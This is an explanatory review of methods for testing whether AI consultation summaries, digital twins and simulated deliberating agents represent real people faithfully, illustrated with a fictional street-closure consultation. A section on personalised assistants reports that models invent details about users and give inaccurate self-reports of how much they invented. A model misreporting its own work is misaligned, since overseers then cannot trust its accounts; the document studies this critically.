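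Zaghouani proposes attaching a record to each clause so that participants can see where it came from. The system would look for contributions similar to the clause, then regenerate the clause without them to estimate whether they influenced it. Asha could ask what her letter influenced, or why a clause about the bus was there, and get an answer such as "contributions 47 and 92", with a confidence level. If the answer was wrong, she could challenge the clause. The regeneration step is an exclusion test, so it would have the usual difficulty when several people made the same point.

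In this design, approval is only one of four terms that the system uses to choose a statement:

score = α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

Coverage measures how well the statement reflects each cluster of opinion, diversity does the same for minority clusters, and erasure penalizes leaving out important criticisms. The Greek letters are weights, which participants' representatives would help to set. Suppose all four weights are 0.25. A bland statement about Mill Lane scores 0.9 for endorsement, 0.5 for coverage, 0.3 for diversity and 0.6 for erasure, for a total of 0.25 × (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.6) = 0.275. A more specific one scores 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, for a higher total of 0.45, even though residents like it less. However, the last three terms rely on embedding similarity, so a sentence that reversed Ben's position could still raise the score.

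### What approval can establish

A consensus statement needs approval however it was produced. If residents rejected a council's statement, the council could not present it as theirs, even if it had used every letter they sent. But approval does not show that people's views were used. A client who signs a solicitor's letter accepts it and adopts it as their own, even if the solicitor copied it from a standard form without listening to them.

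The organisers of a consensus statement may mainly want people to accept it, but a council consults residents because it doesn't know what they think. If the council would have received the same summary without the residents' letters, their approval shows that the guess was acceptable, but the letters added nothing to the text.

Ratings can help show whether people's views were used when there is something to compare them with. Bakker and colleagues found a 0.47-point gap between the ratings of members whose views were included and those whose views were left out. Both groups rated the same statements, so trust in the system or a liking for fluent prose can't easily explain the gap. In Forer's class the equivalent gap would have been zero, because leaving out a student's questionnaire could not have changed the sketch.

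### Three statements without labels

A blind test could settle much of the disagreement. Each resident would read three unlabelled statements in random order and rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7. The system would write one from the opinions of the resident's own group, one from another group's opinions on the same question, and one from the question alone. The averages might follow any of these patterns:

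| Own group | Another group | Question alone | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 5.4 | 5.4 | People would approve about as much if the council consulted nobody |
| 5.5 | 5.4 | 4.2 | Consulting people helps, but it hardly matters which group |
| 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.4 | The group's own opinions earn the extra approval |

The own-group rating is 5.5 in every row, so a council that collected only that rating could not tell the three situations apart. The middle pattern would be fine if the council wanted to know what residents in general think, but it would count against a claim that the system speaks for a particular group. A small gap between groups would also be ambiguous if both groups held similar views, so the test should include some pairs of groups that disagree.

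The question-only statement has to go through the same selection process as the others. If the system picks the best of 16 drafts for the group but writes only one draft from the question alone, the group's statement may win because of the selection. A tester could generate 16 drafts from the question and show residents two of them, one drawn at random and one the system selected using the group's opinions. The gap in approval between those two would measure what selection adds, and the gap between the selected draft and the group's own statement would measure what the opinions add by shaping the drafts.

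Removing the labels can't make the test completely blind, because Ben will recognise a statement that mentions deliveries at half past eight. The tester should collect all the ratings before asking residents which statement came from their own group. With three statements, a resident who guessed would be right a third of the time. Residents should also say whether each statement reflects what they wrote.

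The test would not need to be very large. Suppose the difference between a person's ratings of two statements has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.3 at the usual 0.05 threshold. If every resident were independent, the number needed would be

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1.5 / 0.3)² = 196

Members of a group read the same statements, so their ratings are not independent. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.2 between members' differences, the number of people needed rises by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, to about 353 people in 71 groups. Tessler and colleagues' trial against human mediators had 75 groups.

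The Habermas Machine's virtual citizens' assembly already provides some of the data needed to test whether a system uses people's views, because all its groups discussed the same nine questions. Tessler and colleagues report that positions shifted in the same direction across groups on certain topics. The same arguments may have persuaded most people, or the system may have given every group much the same statement.

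The assembly's public data probably doesn't include the ratings. *Habermas Machine Dataset*, a third-party guide to the project's files, lists comparisons of candidate statements, final rankings, ratings of position statements and survey answers. It mentions no ratings of another group's statement, and the published experiments had no question-only condition. Researchers could still use the texts of the statements for a preliminary check, by measuring whether statements for different groups on the same question differ more than the candidates for a single group do. If they don't, the system was giving different groups much the same text, and members would have had little reason to prefer their own group's statement. If they do, new groups would have to rate the statements to show whether people care about the difference.

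## Does the output reflect this person or only people like them?

Suppose the agent that interviewed Ben later tells the council that he would oppose speed humps on Mill Lane, though he never mentioned them. The agent may have inferred this from what he said about vans and wedding cakes, or it may have given the view that bakers in their fifties tend to hold. Ben is a baker in his fifties, so the answer could be right either way.

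A digital twin is a model meant to answer new questions as one real person would. Researchers disagree about how much of the person a twin captures. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) found that long interviews and surveys brought a twin's answers much closer to the person's own. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model more than 500 of each person's past answers and found that its predictions were hardly more accurate than when it had only their demographics, such as age, income and party.

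### Adding information one step at a time

Both teams used an ablation ladder, which tests the same model on the same questions with increasing amounts of information about the person. It can start with nothing, then add demographics, a short self-description, and a full interview or survey history. The gain at each step is the rise in accuracy on questions whose answers the model has not seen. People don't always repeat their own answers, so the realistic ceiling is how often they do so when asked again. The share of the possible improvement that extra information achieves is

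share = (accuracy with the information − accuracy with demographics) / (people's own consistency − accuracy with demographics)

Park and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, on subjects from their childhoods to their debts. They also had the same people answer the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running US survey of attitudes and circumstances, and repeat it two weeks later. The team first built the twins with GPT-4o and has since repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5, a current model.

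| Information about the person | Accuracy, GPT-4o | Accuracy, Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 56.2% | 60.4% |
| A paragraph the person wrote | 56.2% | 59.7% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 64.9% | 69.3% |
| Two-hour interview | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 68.3% | 72.8% |
| (The person, two weeks later) | 79.5% | 79.5% |

Treating everyone alike by always choosing the sample's most common answer would be right 59.3% of the time. Opus 5.5 did barely better with only demographics, and people's own paragraphs didn't help. The interview added 9 points, or 47% of the possible improvement, and the interview and survey together achieved 65%. Opus 5.5 was about four points more accurate than GPT-4o at every step, but it gained no more from the interview.

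When the researchers deleted 80% of each interview at random, accuracy fell only to 67.1%, so a fifth of the material gave about three-quarters of the gain. This suggests a council might not need two hours with each resident. But random deletion leaves some material on most topics, and a 24-minute interview that covered only a few of them might give lower accuracy. When the researchers replaced the transcripts with bullet points, which removed each person's way of speaking, accuracy was 68.7%, so the gain comes mostly from what people said.

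Some of the gain comes from looking up answers that people gave in their interviews. The researchers removed 27 survey questions that closely matched interview questions, but the interviews still stated the answer to about one in ten of the questions they scored. If demographics alone would have predicted 60% of these answers correctly, reading them off the transcript would add about four points (10% × 40%), nearly half of the gain. For about four questions in ten, the interview gave information from which the answer could be inferred. For example, a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

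The gain was smaller on political attitudes, which are closer to what a council asks about. Here Park and colleagues report kappa, or agreement beyond chance, which was 0.16 with demographics, 0.28 with the interview, 0.41 with the interview and survey, and 0.56 for people's own consistency. The survey answers included other attitudes, so Ben's agent might learn more from a few questions about roads and parking than from his life story. In games played for real money, neither interviews nor surveys made the twins more accurate. (Three of the authors have since founded a company that develops such simulations.)

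### When 500 answers add almost nothing

Peng and colleagues ran 19 new studies with people who had already answered more than 500 questions on topics such as their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The studies measured 164 outcomes, including attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article. The twins, built on GPT-4.1, also answered the questions in these studies. Accuracy was 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 1 − 1/6 = 0.83.

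| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None, with random answers and no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 past answers, including demographics | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Giving the twins the full set of answers raised accuracy by only 0.002 over demographics alone, a difference that chance could explain. These twins' answers were also closer to those of the demographics-only twins (average distance 0.132) than to those of the people themselves (0.252). But the correlation rose from 0.145 to 0.197, so the extra answers did help predict which people would score higher than others.

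Twins can score well on accuracy and poorly on correlation, or the reverse, because accuracy measures how close their answers are to the people's, while correlation measures whether the two sets of answers rise and fall together.

| | Asha | Ben | Carol | Dev | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents' own ratings | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | | |
| Twins that all give the same answer | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.92 | None |
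| Twins that are always one point low | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.83 | 1 |

The identical twins are more accurate because the residents' ratings are all near 5, but these twins can't show that Carol trusts the council more than Ben does. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence of individuality unless the default output scores much lower. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes an earlier test of twins built from the same 500 answers. The reported accuracy was 0.72, or 0.88 relative to people's own consistency, but Peng and colleagues point out that the test had no demographics-only condition.

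Correlation can also mislead, depending on what the researchers correlate. In their personality test, Park and colleagues correlated each person's scores on five traits with their twin's scores. Twins given only demographics reached 0.73, even though their average error was no smaller than that from predicting the sample average for everyone. The correlation was presumably high because most people are more agreeable than anxious, so a generic profile gets the order of the traits roughly right. Peng and colleagues correlated answers across people, one question at a time, which is a better test of whether twins capture differences between people.

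The two teams' results may differ because the information matched the questions more closely in Park and colleagues' study. The GSS asks about work, religion, family and politics, which the interviews and the other survey answers also cover, whereas a personality test has less bearing on what someone thinks of hiring algorithms. The models probably explain little of the difference, since Park and colleagues found as large a gain with GPT-4o, while Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro without improving on GPT-4.1.

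Another experiment by Peng and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained a conventional statistical model to predict answers to a question from the same 500 past answers, using as many as 650 participants' answers to that question as training data. For other participants, the correlation between its predictions and their actual answers stayed below 0.29. The past answers evidently contained little information about the new ones, so the language model's failure to use them can't fully explain the twins' weak correlation.

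*Answering the persona, not the person* (November 2026) also found no gain in accuracy, which was 0.765 with demographics and 0.757 with 500 of the person's own answers. Its sample was too small to rule out a gain in correlation.

### Individuals and caricatures

A twin that differs from the default may still be a caricature. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, proposed a two-part test. The first part, individuation, checks whether a classifier can tell a simulation of a group from the default output on the same topic. The second, exaggeration, measures where the simulation falls on a line in embedding space between text on the topic by nobody in particular and text by the group on no particular topic. Suppose a simulated shopkeeper, asked about Mill Lane, writes mostly about hard-working small businesses and hardly mentions the road. The text is easy to tell from the default and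 lies far towards the "shopkeeper" end, so it counts as a caricature.

This test uses no human data, so it can't show that the exaggeration is false, because some real shopkeepers do write like that. Survey answers allow a direct comparison between twins and real people. Among Park and colleagues' participants, political and social attitudes had an average correlation of 0.26 with ideology, ignoring sign. Among Opus 5.5 twins given only demographics, it was 0.57, so the twins' opinions followed their politics about twice as closely as real people's do. Giving the twins the interview and survey answers reduced it to 0.38.

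The same study included a version of the individuation test. Twins given only demographics gave the same answer as a twin given no information 75% of the time, and the same answer as the person 61% of the time. With the interview and survey, the figures were 64% and 73%. Rich information therefore brought the twins closer to the person than to the default.

Simulations can also understate differences between groups. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, asked models to rate, as a man and as a woman, how much harm various claims could do to particular groups. They compared the gap between the two ratings with the gap between men and women in a small human sample. On claims about abortion, an early version of GPT-3.5 overstated the gap by 1.14 points, while GPT-4 and Llama 3 understated it by 0.89. If a new model exaggerates less, its developer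 should check that it isn't giving everyone the default instead.

### Uniform answers within a group

A model can get a group's most common view right and still be wrong about many of its members. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025) described 395 combinations of sex, race, education and religion to GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, and asked about abortion and unauthorised immigration. It then compared the probabilities the models gave each answer with responses to a 2020 US election survey.

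Their measure, the variation ratio, is 1 minus the share of the group that gives the most common answer. If 16 of 20 shopkeepers oppose the closure, the ratio is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The table shows how many groups had a ratio below 0.05, which means more than 95% of their members gave the same answer.

| | Abortion | Immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | 40% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | Nearly 100% |
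| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 80% | Nearly 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 40% | Nearly 100% |

The survey figures make real groups look more uniform than they are. With 6,475 respondents in 395 groups, the average group had about 16 people, but many must have had only one or two, and a group of one is always unanimous. When Li and colleagues weighted the groups by population, the most common answer on abortion averaged only 56% support within a group. The models therefore probably exceed real groups' uniformity by more than the table suggests.

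Li and colleagues argue that a model trained to be accurate will favour the most common answer. If 60% of shopkeepers oppose the closure, a model that always answers "oppose" will match a randomly chosen shopkeeper 60% of the time, but it will never give the minority's view. A model that randomly answers "oppose" 60% of the time and "support" 40% of the time will give both views, but it will match only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time.

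The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't describe the first stage of training, where a model is usually scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. A 60/40 split would score best there, because a model that gave the minority's answer no probability would get an infinite penalty whenever that answer came up. Later training, which rewards complete responses, is a likelier cause. Li and colleagues tested only chat models, which had been through both stages, so their results can't separate their effects.

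GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 are now old, but Park and colleagues found uniformity in Opus 5.5 too. When it had only demographics, its answers varied 70% as much as participants' did, as measured by the standard deviation, and it gave all 1,052 twins the same answer about how happy they were. GPT-4o had shown little of this narrowing, so newer models don't necessarily give more varied answers. With the interview and survey, Opus 5.5's answers varied 87% as much as participants' did. A good predictor should produce about this much variation, because the best guess about an uncertain answer is usually near the average. Park and colleagues' conventional statistical model reached 85%. Guessing near the average is sensible when predicting one resident's answer, but a council that simulated 600 residents this way would see too few unusual opinions.

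### Where a neutral answer should fall

If a model simulates groups consistently, its answers for small groups should add up to its answer for the larger group that contains them. Li and colleagues found that they often don't. When the description gave sex, race and education, GPT-4's leading answer on abortion was that the law should always allow it. When the description also gave religion, the leading answer across the simulated population was that the law should allow it only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. GPT-4's estimate of public opinion therefore depended on which traits the description included.

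In a later version of their paper, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) turn this idea into a check that needs no human data. If a model's simulated men rate a claim's harmfulness at 2 on average and its simulated women rate it at 4, the average person can't rate it at 5. The neutral rating should satisfy

neutral = q × (men's average) + (1 − q) × (women's average)

where q, the share of men in the implied population, is between 0 and 1. The weak test asks how often this holds across the claims on a topic. The strong test asks whether the same q works for all of them. Suppose a model simulates ratings of two proposals for Mill Lane.

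| Proposal | Shopkeepers | Parents | Neutral | Implied share of shopkeepers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the road at drop-off time | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0.33 |
| Close one lane | 3 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.75 |

Both neutral ratings fall between the two groups' ratings, so they pass the weak test. Unless noise explains the difference, they fail the strong test, because one rating implies that one-third of the population are shopkeepers and the other implies that three-quarters of the same population are.

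Neumann and colleagues tested six models on four divisive topics, asking for a neutral view in four different ways, which gave 96 combinations. The neutral rating fell between the two groups' ratings on at least 80% of claims in only 12 combinations, and on at least 90% in only two. A single value of q was plausible for the whole topic in 19 combinations. The models included GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini but none of the current leading ones.

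A failure can be less serious than it sounds. GPT-5 mini's simulated men and women rated abortion claims only 0.10 points apart on average, and when two groups are that close, a neutral rating can easily fall just outside the range between them. Testers should report how far outside it falls. Passing doesn't show that the model has simulated either group correctly, since the neutral rating can lie between two wrong ratings.

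### Details the user never gave

Personalised assistants also fill gaps in their information about a person. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 fictional users and had the models do six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift for the user or describing the user's home. They divided the responses into 143,616 claims about the users, and another model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted each claim into one of four classes. The examples below assume that Ben has mentioned only his bakery, his 8:30 deliveries and his Sunday bike rides.

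| Class | Basis for the claim | Example | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The user stated it | He takes deliveries at half past eight | 25.9% |
| Reasonable | One common-sense step from what the user stated | He probably has a bicycle | 32.5% |
| Stereotype | What people associate with the user's job or group | He prefers traditional ways of doing things | 10.5% |
| Fabricated | None | He has two daughters | 31.1% |

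Sun and colleagues count stereotypes and fabrications as over-inference, even when the claim turns out to be true. If Ben does have two daughters, the model still only guessed, just as a default summary can suit the residents by chance. The over-inference rate averaged 41.6% and ranged from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B, with GPT-5.5 at 38.5%. One human annotator checked whether 400 of the claims were over-inferences and agreed with the judge on 95% of them.

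The 41.6% average depends heavily on the tasks. Over-inference was 57.8% when models described the user's home and 27.0% when they chose a gift. Nobody could describe a stranger's home from three facts without inventing things, so the average isn't an estimate for everyday use. The gift figure is more worrying, because the models could have relied on interests the user had mentioned.

Sun and colleagues had each model check its own work by sorting its claims into the same four classes. Qwen3-8B reported an over-inference rate of 13.0% when the judge found 48.7%, while Kimi-K2.5 reported 58.2% when the judge found 43.1%. Across the 12 models, the self-reported rates had a rank correlation of −0.60 with the judge's, so models that reported less over-inference tended to produce more, and the model that reported the least produced the most. Sun and colleagues suggest that some models label their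 own claims more strictly than others do.

The evidence that the relationship is truly reversed is weak. The confidence interval runs from −0.90 to 0.06, and two small models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o mini, account for much of the result. Without them, the published rates give a correlation of −0.33 across ten models, which could easily be chance. The safer conclusion is that self-reported rates are no use for comparing models. They are more useful for comparing responses from the same model. For nine of the 12 models, when a response with more over-inference than usual was paired with one that had less, the first got the higher self-reported rate more than 75% of the time.

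Details a model invents can also become part of the user's profile. In a pilot with two fictional users, GPT-5.5's stored profiles grew from about 18 inferred attributes to 125 over eight rounds of conversation. One still included an "urban professional lifestyle" after the user had described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. Models were instructed to keep earlier attributes, which explains some of the growth. But if a tester swaps a profile like this for another user's, the answers may change because of the model's guesses, and the tester would mistake that for use of what the person said. Sun and colleagues recommend marking each stored item as stated, inferred from identified evidence, or generated without evidence, which would let a tester swap only the stated items.

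### Two people of the same type

An ablation ladder can't rule out that another person's interview would have helped as much. A decisive test would therefore replace the person's interview with someone else's while keeping the demographics and the amount of information the same.

Suppose Ben has a match, Graham, who is the same age and has the same education, income, politics and kind of shop. The tester builds a twin of each man from his demographics and an interview of similar length on the same topics. Both twins use the same model and instructions. They then answer yes-or-no questions on which Ben and Graham disagreed, and on which each man repeated his own answer two weeks later.

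If the model returns only the type, it gives both twins the same answer to each question, which is right for one man and wrong for the other. It therefore scores exactly 50%, and random variation between runs won't change that on average. With 40 questions there are 80 answers to score. Getting 41 right would mean the interviews have added almost nothing to the demographics, while getting 60 right would mean the model is using something particular to each man.

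The tester should first delete any passage that states the answer to a question, so that the twins can't copy it. The questions should also range from subjects close to the interview to unrelated ones, because this difference probably explains why Park and colleagues' results differ from Peng and colleagues'. Park and colleagues have the interviews, demographics and repeated answers needed for such a test, but they have not released the interviews. Peng and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could run a version of the test with survey answers in place of interviews, although that version might have to include questions that people answered only once.

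## Are contributors lost at random or by kind?

A six-sentence summary of 600 letters has to leave out most of what people wrote. On a lenient view, this counts against a system only if the omissions follow a pattern, for instance if bakers are left out more often than parents, or if the summary changes what somebody said. On a stricter view, random omissions count too. Ben wrote so that the council would know about his deliveries, and if the council never reads about them, it hardly matters to him whether he was unlucky or the model tends to leave out bakers.

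Treating every letter alike doesn't protect every point equally. Suppose a model gives each letter a 10% chance of getting its point into the summary, whoever wrote it. A point that k people make then survives with probability

1 − 0.9ᵏ

A point made in 20 letters has an 88% chance of being kept, but a point that only Ben makes has a 10% chance. Rare points disappear far more often than common ones, even when the model omits letters at random. Some gap between majority and minority opinions is therefore normal, and a system does worse than chance only if its gap is larger than random omission would produce.

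### Minority opinions

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* measured such gaps on whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the country and on how AI had changed people's lives. For each question, 1,000 new US participants wrote an opinion and said whether they thought it differed from that of most people in the country. Models summarised all 1,000 opinions together. DeliberationJudge, the automatic judge trained on human ratings, then predicted how well each summary reflected each person's perspective.

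Every model's summaries scored lower for people who thought they were in a minority than for everyone else. The researchers also looked at semantic outliers, people whose opinions were unusual in meaning, and used random groups of the same size as a control. The last column shows the gaps converted to points on the original five-point rating scale.

| Group compared with everyone else | Gap on the 0-to-1 scale | Gap in rating points |
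|---|---|---|
| Self-described minority, tariffs | Up to 0.08 | Up to 0.64 |
| Self-described minority, AI | About 0.02 | About 0.16 |
| Semantic outliers | 0.03 to 0.04 | 0.24 to 0.32 |
| Random groups | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.01 to 0.02 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the minority gaps, because even the smallest is at least ten times the gap for random groups. The tariff gap is also fairly large for this test. The best and worst of the 18 models in the main benchmark differed by between 0.05 and 0.1 on representativeness, so a person in the minority could lose about as much as everyone would if the council replaced the best model with the worst.

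An average gap of 0.64 points could mean that everyone in the minority is served slightly worse. It could also mean that 16% of them fall from a rating of 5 to 1 and the rest lose nothing (0.16 × 4 = 0.64), which would be much more serious. DeliberationJudge is too unreliable about individuals to tell these cases apart.

Part of the gap may also be appropriate. If nine residents in ten support the closure, an accurate summary will mostly describe support, so Ben will find less of his perspective in it than Carol finds of hers. The researchers attribute the larger gap on tariffs to the small number of self-described minority opinions on that topic. The judge could also widen the gap, since it may be less reliable on opinions unlike those in its training data.

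To separate these effects from omission, the researchers could hand-write a summary that states every position in proportion to its support, then score it with the same judge. If the minority still scored 0.05 lower, only the remaining 0.03 of a 0.08 gap would be attributable to the model.

The self-described minority and the semantic outliers barely overlapped. This can happen because people compared themselves with the whole country and can misjudge what most people think, and because someone can hold a popular position for an unusual reason. On Mill Lane, Ben knows that most residents disagree with him, but his letter may read much like any other shopkeeper's. Asha agrees with the majority, but she may be the only person who mentioned the number 12 bus. A council that used embeddings to find unusual letters would protect Asha's point and could easily miss Ben's. It could also miss a larger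 group, such as the distrustful cluster in the Canadian consultation, because the 193 members' responses resembled one another.

### The order of contributions

People can also lose out because of where their contribution falls in the input, but the current text of the DeliberationBank paper isn't good evidence of this. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026), an essay in favour of AI support for democratic deliberation, cites that paper, which Pei and Pentland co-authored, as showing that summaries are sensitive to input order. The paper's introduction still lists order bias among the findings, but a test of two models on two topics in the appendix found no consistent pattern. That test is too small to show that order never matters.

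*Identifying Algorithmic and Domain-Specific Bias in Parliamentary Debate Summarisation* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) provides much better evidence. The current version uses 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates in 2005 and 2006, when the Parliament still published official translations of its transcripts. Five models summarised each debate by four methods, from both the original languages and the English translation, producing 2,000 summaries.

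To score a summary, the researchers gave it to another model, Qwen3, and asked what the summary attributed to a particular speaker. They compared Qwen3's answer with the speaker's actual speech using BERTScore, which matches words in two texts by their embeddings. Three experts checked the answers for 30 speakers and rated the extraction accurate in 96% of their judgements.

A made-up debate between three people about office snacks illustrates why they scored each speaker separately.

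| Summary of the made-up debate | Score for the text as a whole | Average score by speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Accurate, but in different words | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Two speakers' opinions exchanged | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| One speaker left out | 0.71 | 0.51 |

When the researchers compared whole texts, the summary that swapped two people's opinions scored higher than the accurate paraphrase. When they scored by speaker, the paraphrase scored slightly higher. Paraphrasing lowered the score by 0.21 and swapping two opinions lowered it by 0.27, so a low score can still reflect a difference in wording.

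Cunningham and colleagues then estimated how a speaker's score depends on when they spoke. With x as the position in the debate, from 0 for the start to 1 for the end, and μ as the expected score, their equation for ordinary summaries is

log[μ / (1 − μ)] = β₀ + β₁x + β₂x²

For Claude Sonnet 4, the three coefficients are −0.174, −4.410 and 3.311. Halfway through a debate, the right-hand side is −0.174 − 2.205 + 0.828 = −1.55, which gives μ = 1/(1 + e^1.55) = 0.17. The same calculation gives the other scores below. "Flat" means the model summarised the debate in one step. "Hierarchical" means it first extracted each speaker's issues, positions, arguments and proposals, then combined them in stages. The hierarchical figures are for the deeper of two such methods.

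| Model | Flat: start, middle, end | Hierarchical: start, middle, end |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.44, 0.47, 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46, 0.17, 0.22 | 0.38, 0.26, 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35, 0.18, 0.20 | 0.26, 0.21, 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14, 0.08, 0.19 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 0.09, 0.06, 0.11 | 0.10, 0.09, 0.09 |

The Claude models favoured early speakers, while Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured late ones and left out many people in the middle entirely. GPT-5 was the most even. Hierarchical summarising reduced the differences in every model, but partly by lowering the scores of the people who had done best. With Haiku 4.5, the first speaker lost 0.09 and the middle speaker gained only 0.03. The trade-off was better with Sonnet 4 and Phi-4, where the middle speakers gained 0.09 and 0.07.

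Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on order bias, but it made GPT-5's summaries less faithful overall. By the same calculation, the instruction lowered the score of a speaker in the middle from 0.42 to 0.28.

How the organiser arranges the input determines whether order bias excludes contributors at random or by kind. If a council's file lists letters by date, the model may overlook people who heard about the consultation late, or a campaign whose supporters all wrote in the same week. Shuffling the letters removes the link between a letter's position and the kind of resident who wrote it. In a parliamentary debate, shuffling would separate replies from the speeches they answer, so hierarchical summarising is more useful there.

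Repeated shuffling also helps distinguish bad luck from a pattern. Suppose the council generates ten summaries of a small consultation, shuffling the letters each time, and each summary has an even chance of including any given resident's main point. If position alone decided which points were included, a resident would be left out of all ten with probability (½)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Someone who is always left out has probably been excluded because of what they wrote or how they wrote it. In a large consultation, where the chance of inclusion might be 10%, about 35% of residents would be left out of all ten by luck. The council should then compare how often different groups are included, instead of trying to explain each person's absence.

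### Language and party

Shuffling can't remove a bias against a speaker's language. Cunningham and colleagues used the number of Wikipedia articles in a language as a rough guide to how much of it the models had seen in training. The models represented speakers of less common languages less faithfully, although the effect was smaller than that of speaking order. The bias remained when the models worked from official English translations, and hierarchical summarising helped little.

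Some of this penalty may come from the translations and the measurement. The Parliament often translated speeches through a third language, which can lose detail, and the embeddings used for scoring are less reliable for languages with little data. The researchers could check this by scoring the official translations against the original speeches. Any penalty in that comparison would come from the translation or the scoring, since no model would have summarised the speeches.

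Speakers from left-of-centre parties were also better represented in the Claude models' summaries. Phi-4 showed the same tendency, but only with hierarchical summarising. Its flat summaries left out so many people because of when they spoke that the researchers could not detect a difference between parties. Correcting one source of omission can therefore expose another, so an audit should check again for group differences after any such correction.

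To see whether the summaries left out the disadvantaged parties or misrepresented them, the researchers split the score into recall (how much of a speech reaches the summary) and precision (how much of what the summary attributes to the speaker has support in the speech). The left-of-centre advantage was mainly in recall, so speakers from other parties lost content more than they were credited with views they had not expressed. However, a model can score high on precision by leaving people out, because a speaker the summary ignores gets a perfect precision score of 1.

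The party result doesn't establish that the models respond to party itself. The published equation for party accounts for speaking order but not for language or the length of a speech. If most members of one party spoke a less common language, a language penalty would look like a partisan one. A tester could check this with a counterfactual swap, changing the party label on a speech but not its words, to see whether the speaker's recall changes. If recall stays the same, the label isn't the cause, and the tester can examine the speech's content, language and style.

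An earlier version of the study, which used older models and 93 debates from 2019 onwards, also reports that certain speakers were systematically under-represented or misattributed. Low precision is only indirect evidence of misattribution, because invented and distorted claims lower it as well. An auditor can check for misattribution more directly by comparing each reconstruction with everyone's contribution. If the opinion given for Carol in the Mill Lane summary has a similarity of 0.30 to her letter and 0.70 to Ben's, the summary has probably attributed his objection to her. In a parliament, the auditor should also record whether the two speakers belong to the same party, because a mix-up between colleagues may still leave readers with the right idea of each party's position, while one between opponents can reverse it.

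### Simulated groups that agree too readily

When agents deliberate on people's behalf, a dissenting view can disappear before anyone writes a summary. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) compared 100 human groups with groups of agents. The people had discussed the Wason card task, a puzzle about which of four cards you must turn over to test a rule. Each agent replaced one participant and started with that person's answer from before the discussion. The agents ran on a DeepSeek model in either ordinary chat mode or reasoning mode.

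The human baseline depends heavily on how one counts consensus.

| Human groups and answers counted | Groups in full agreement |
|---|---|
| All 100 groups, using each member's last recorded answer | 24.0% |
| Answers that members actually submitted (98 groups) | 52.0% |
| Only members who posted a message (100 groups) | 57.0% |
| Only groups in which everyone posted (45 groups) | 51.1% |

About a fifth of the human participants never posted anything, while agents almost never stayed silent. In the strictest count, one silent member with an outdated answer is enough to prevent full agreement, so comparing agents with the human rate of 24% would exaggerate the difference. In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, agents reached full agreement 85.2% of the time in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. These rates were 34 and 44 percentage points above the human rate, compared with 62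 and 72 in the strictest count. Shao chose the narrower comparison after seeing the results, which is a weakness, but the gaps based on submitted answers were almost identical.

Agents in the two modes seem to have reached agreement differently. When Shao hid the agents' messages from one another, full agreement in chat mode fell from 87% to 31%, so those agents had mostly influenced each other. In reasoning mode it fell only from 100% to 91%. Most of those agents apparently solved the puzzle themselves and arrived at the same answer, whatever their participant had believed. Only 17.1% kept their assigned answer throughout, and the agents' individual accuracy rose from 11% to 85%. They were again producing the default output, though their agreement could be mistaken for successful deliberation.

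When Shao replaced the puzzle's letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", reasoning groups still agreed 98.7% of the time, but 74.0% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. Telling agents to stay in role reduced full agreement in chat mode from 98.7% to 81.7%. Reminding them of their original answer at every turn did not reduce it further.

Other tasks give less consistent results. In a classroom study by Shao, with 20 people discussing the ethics of AI in hiring, agents held their opinions more firmly than people did. That subject is closer to a consultation than a logic puzzle is, but five groups are too few for a firm conclusion. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to simulate advisory groups in three foreign-policy experiments. When choosing between a risky and a safer policy, agents in groups with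 a leader disagreed slightly more than people did (average variance 0.178, compared with 0.142). They disagreed less than people did when judging an adversary's intentions or a proposal that might have come from one.

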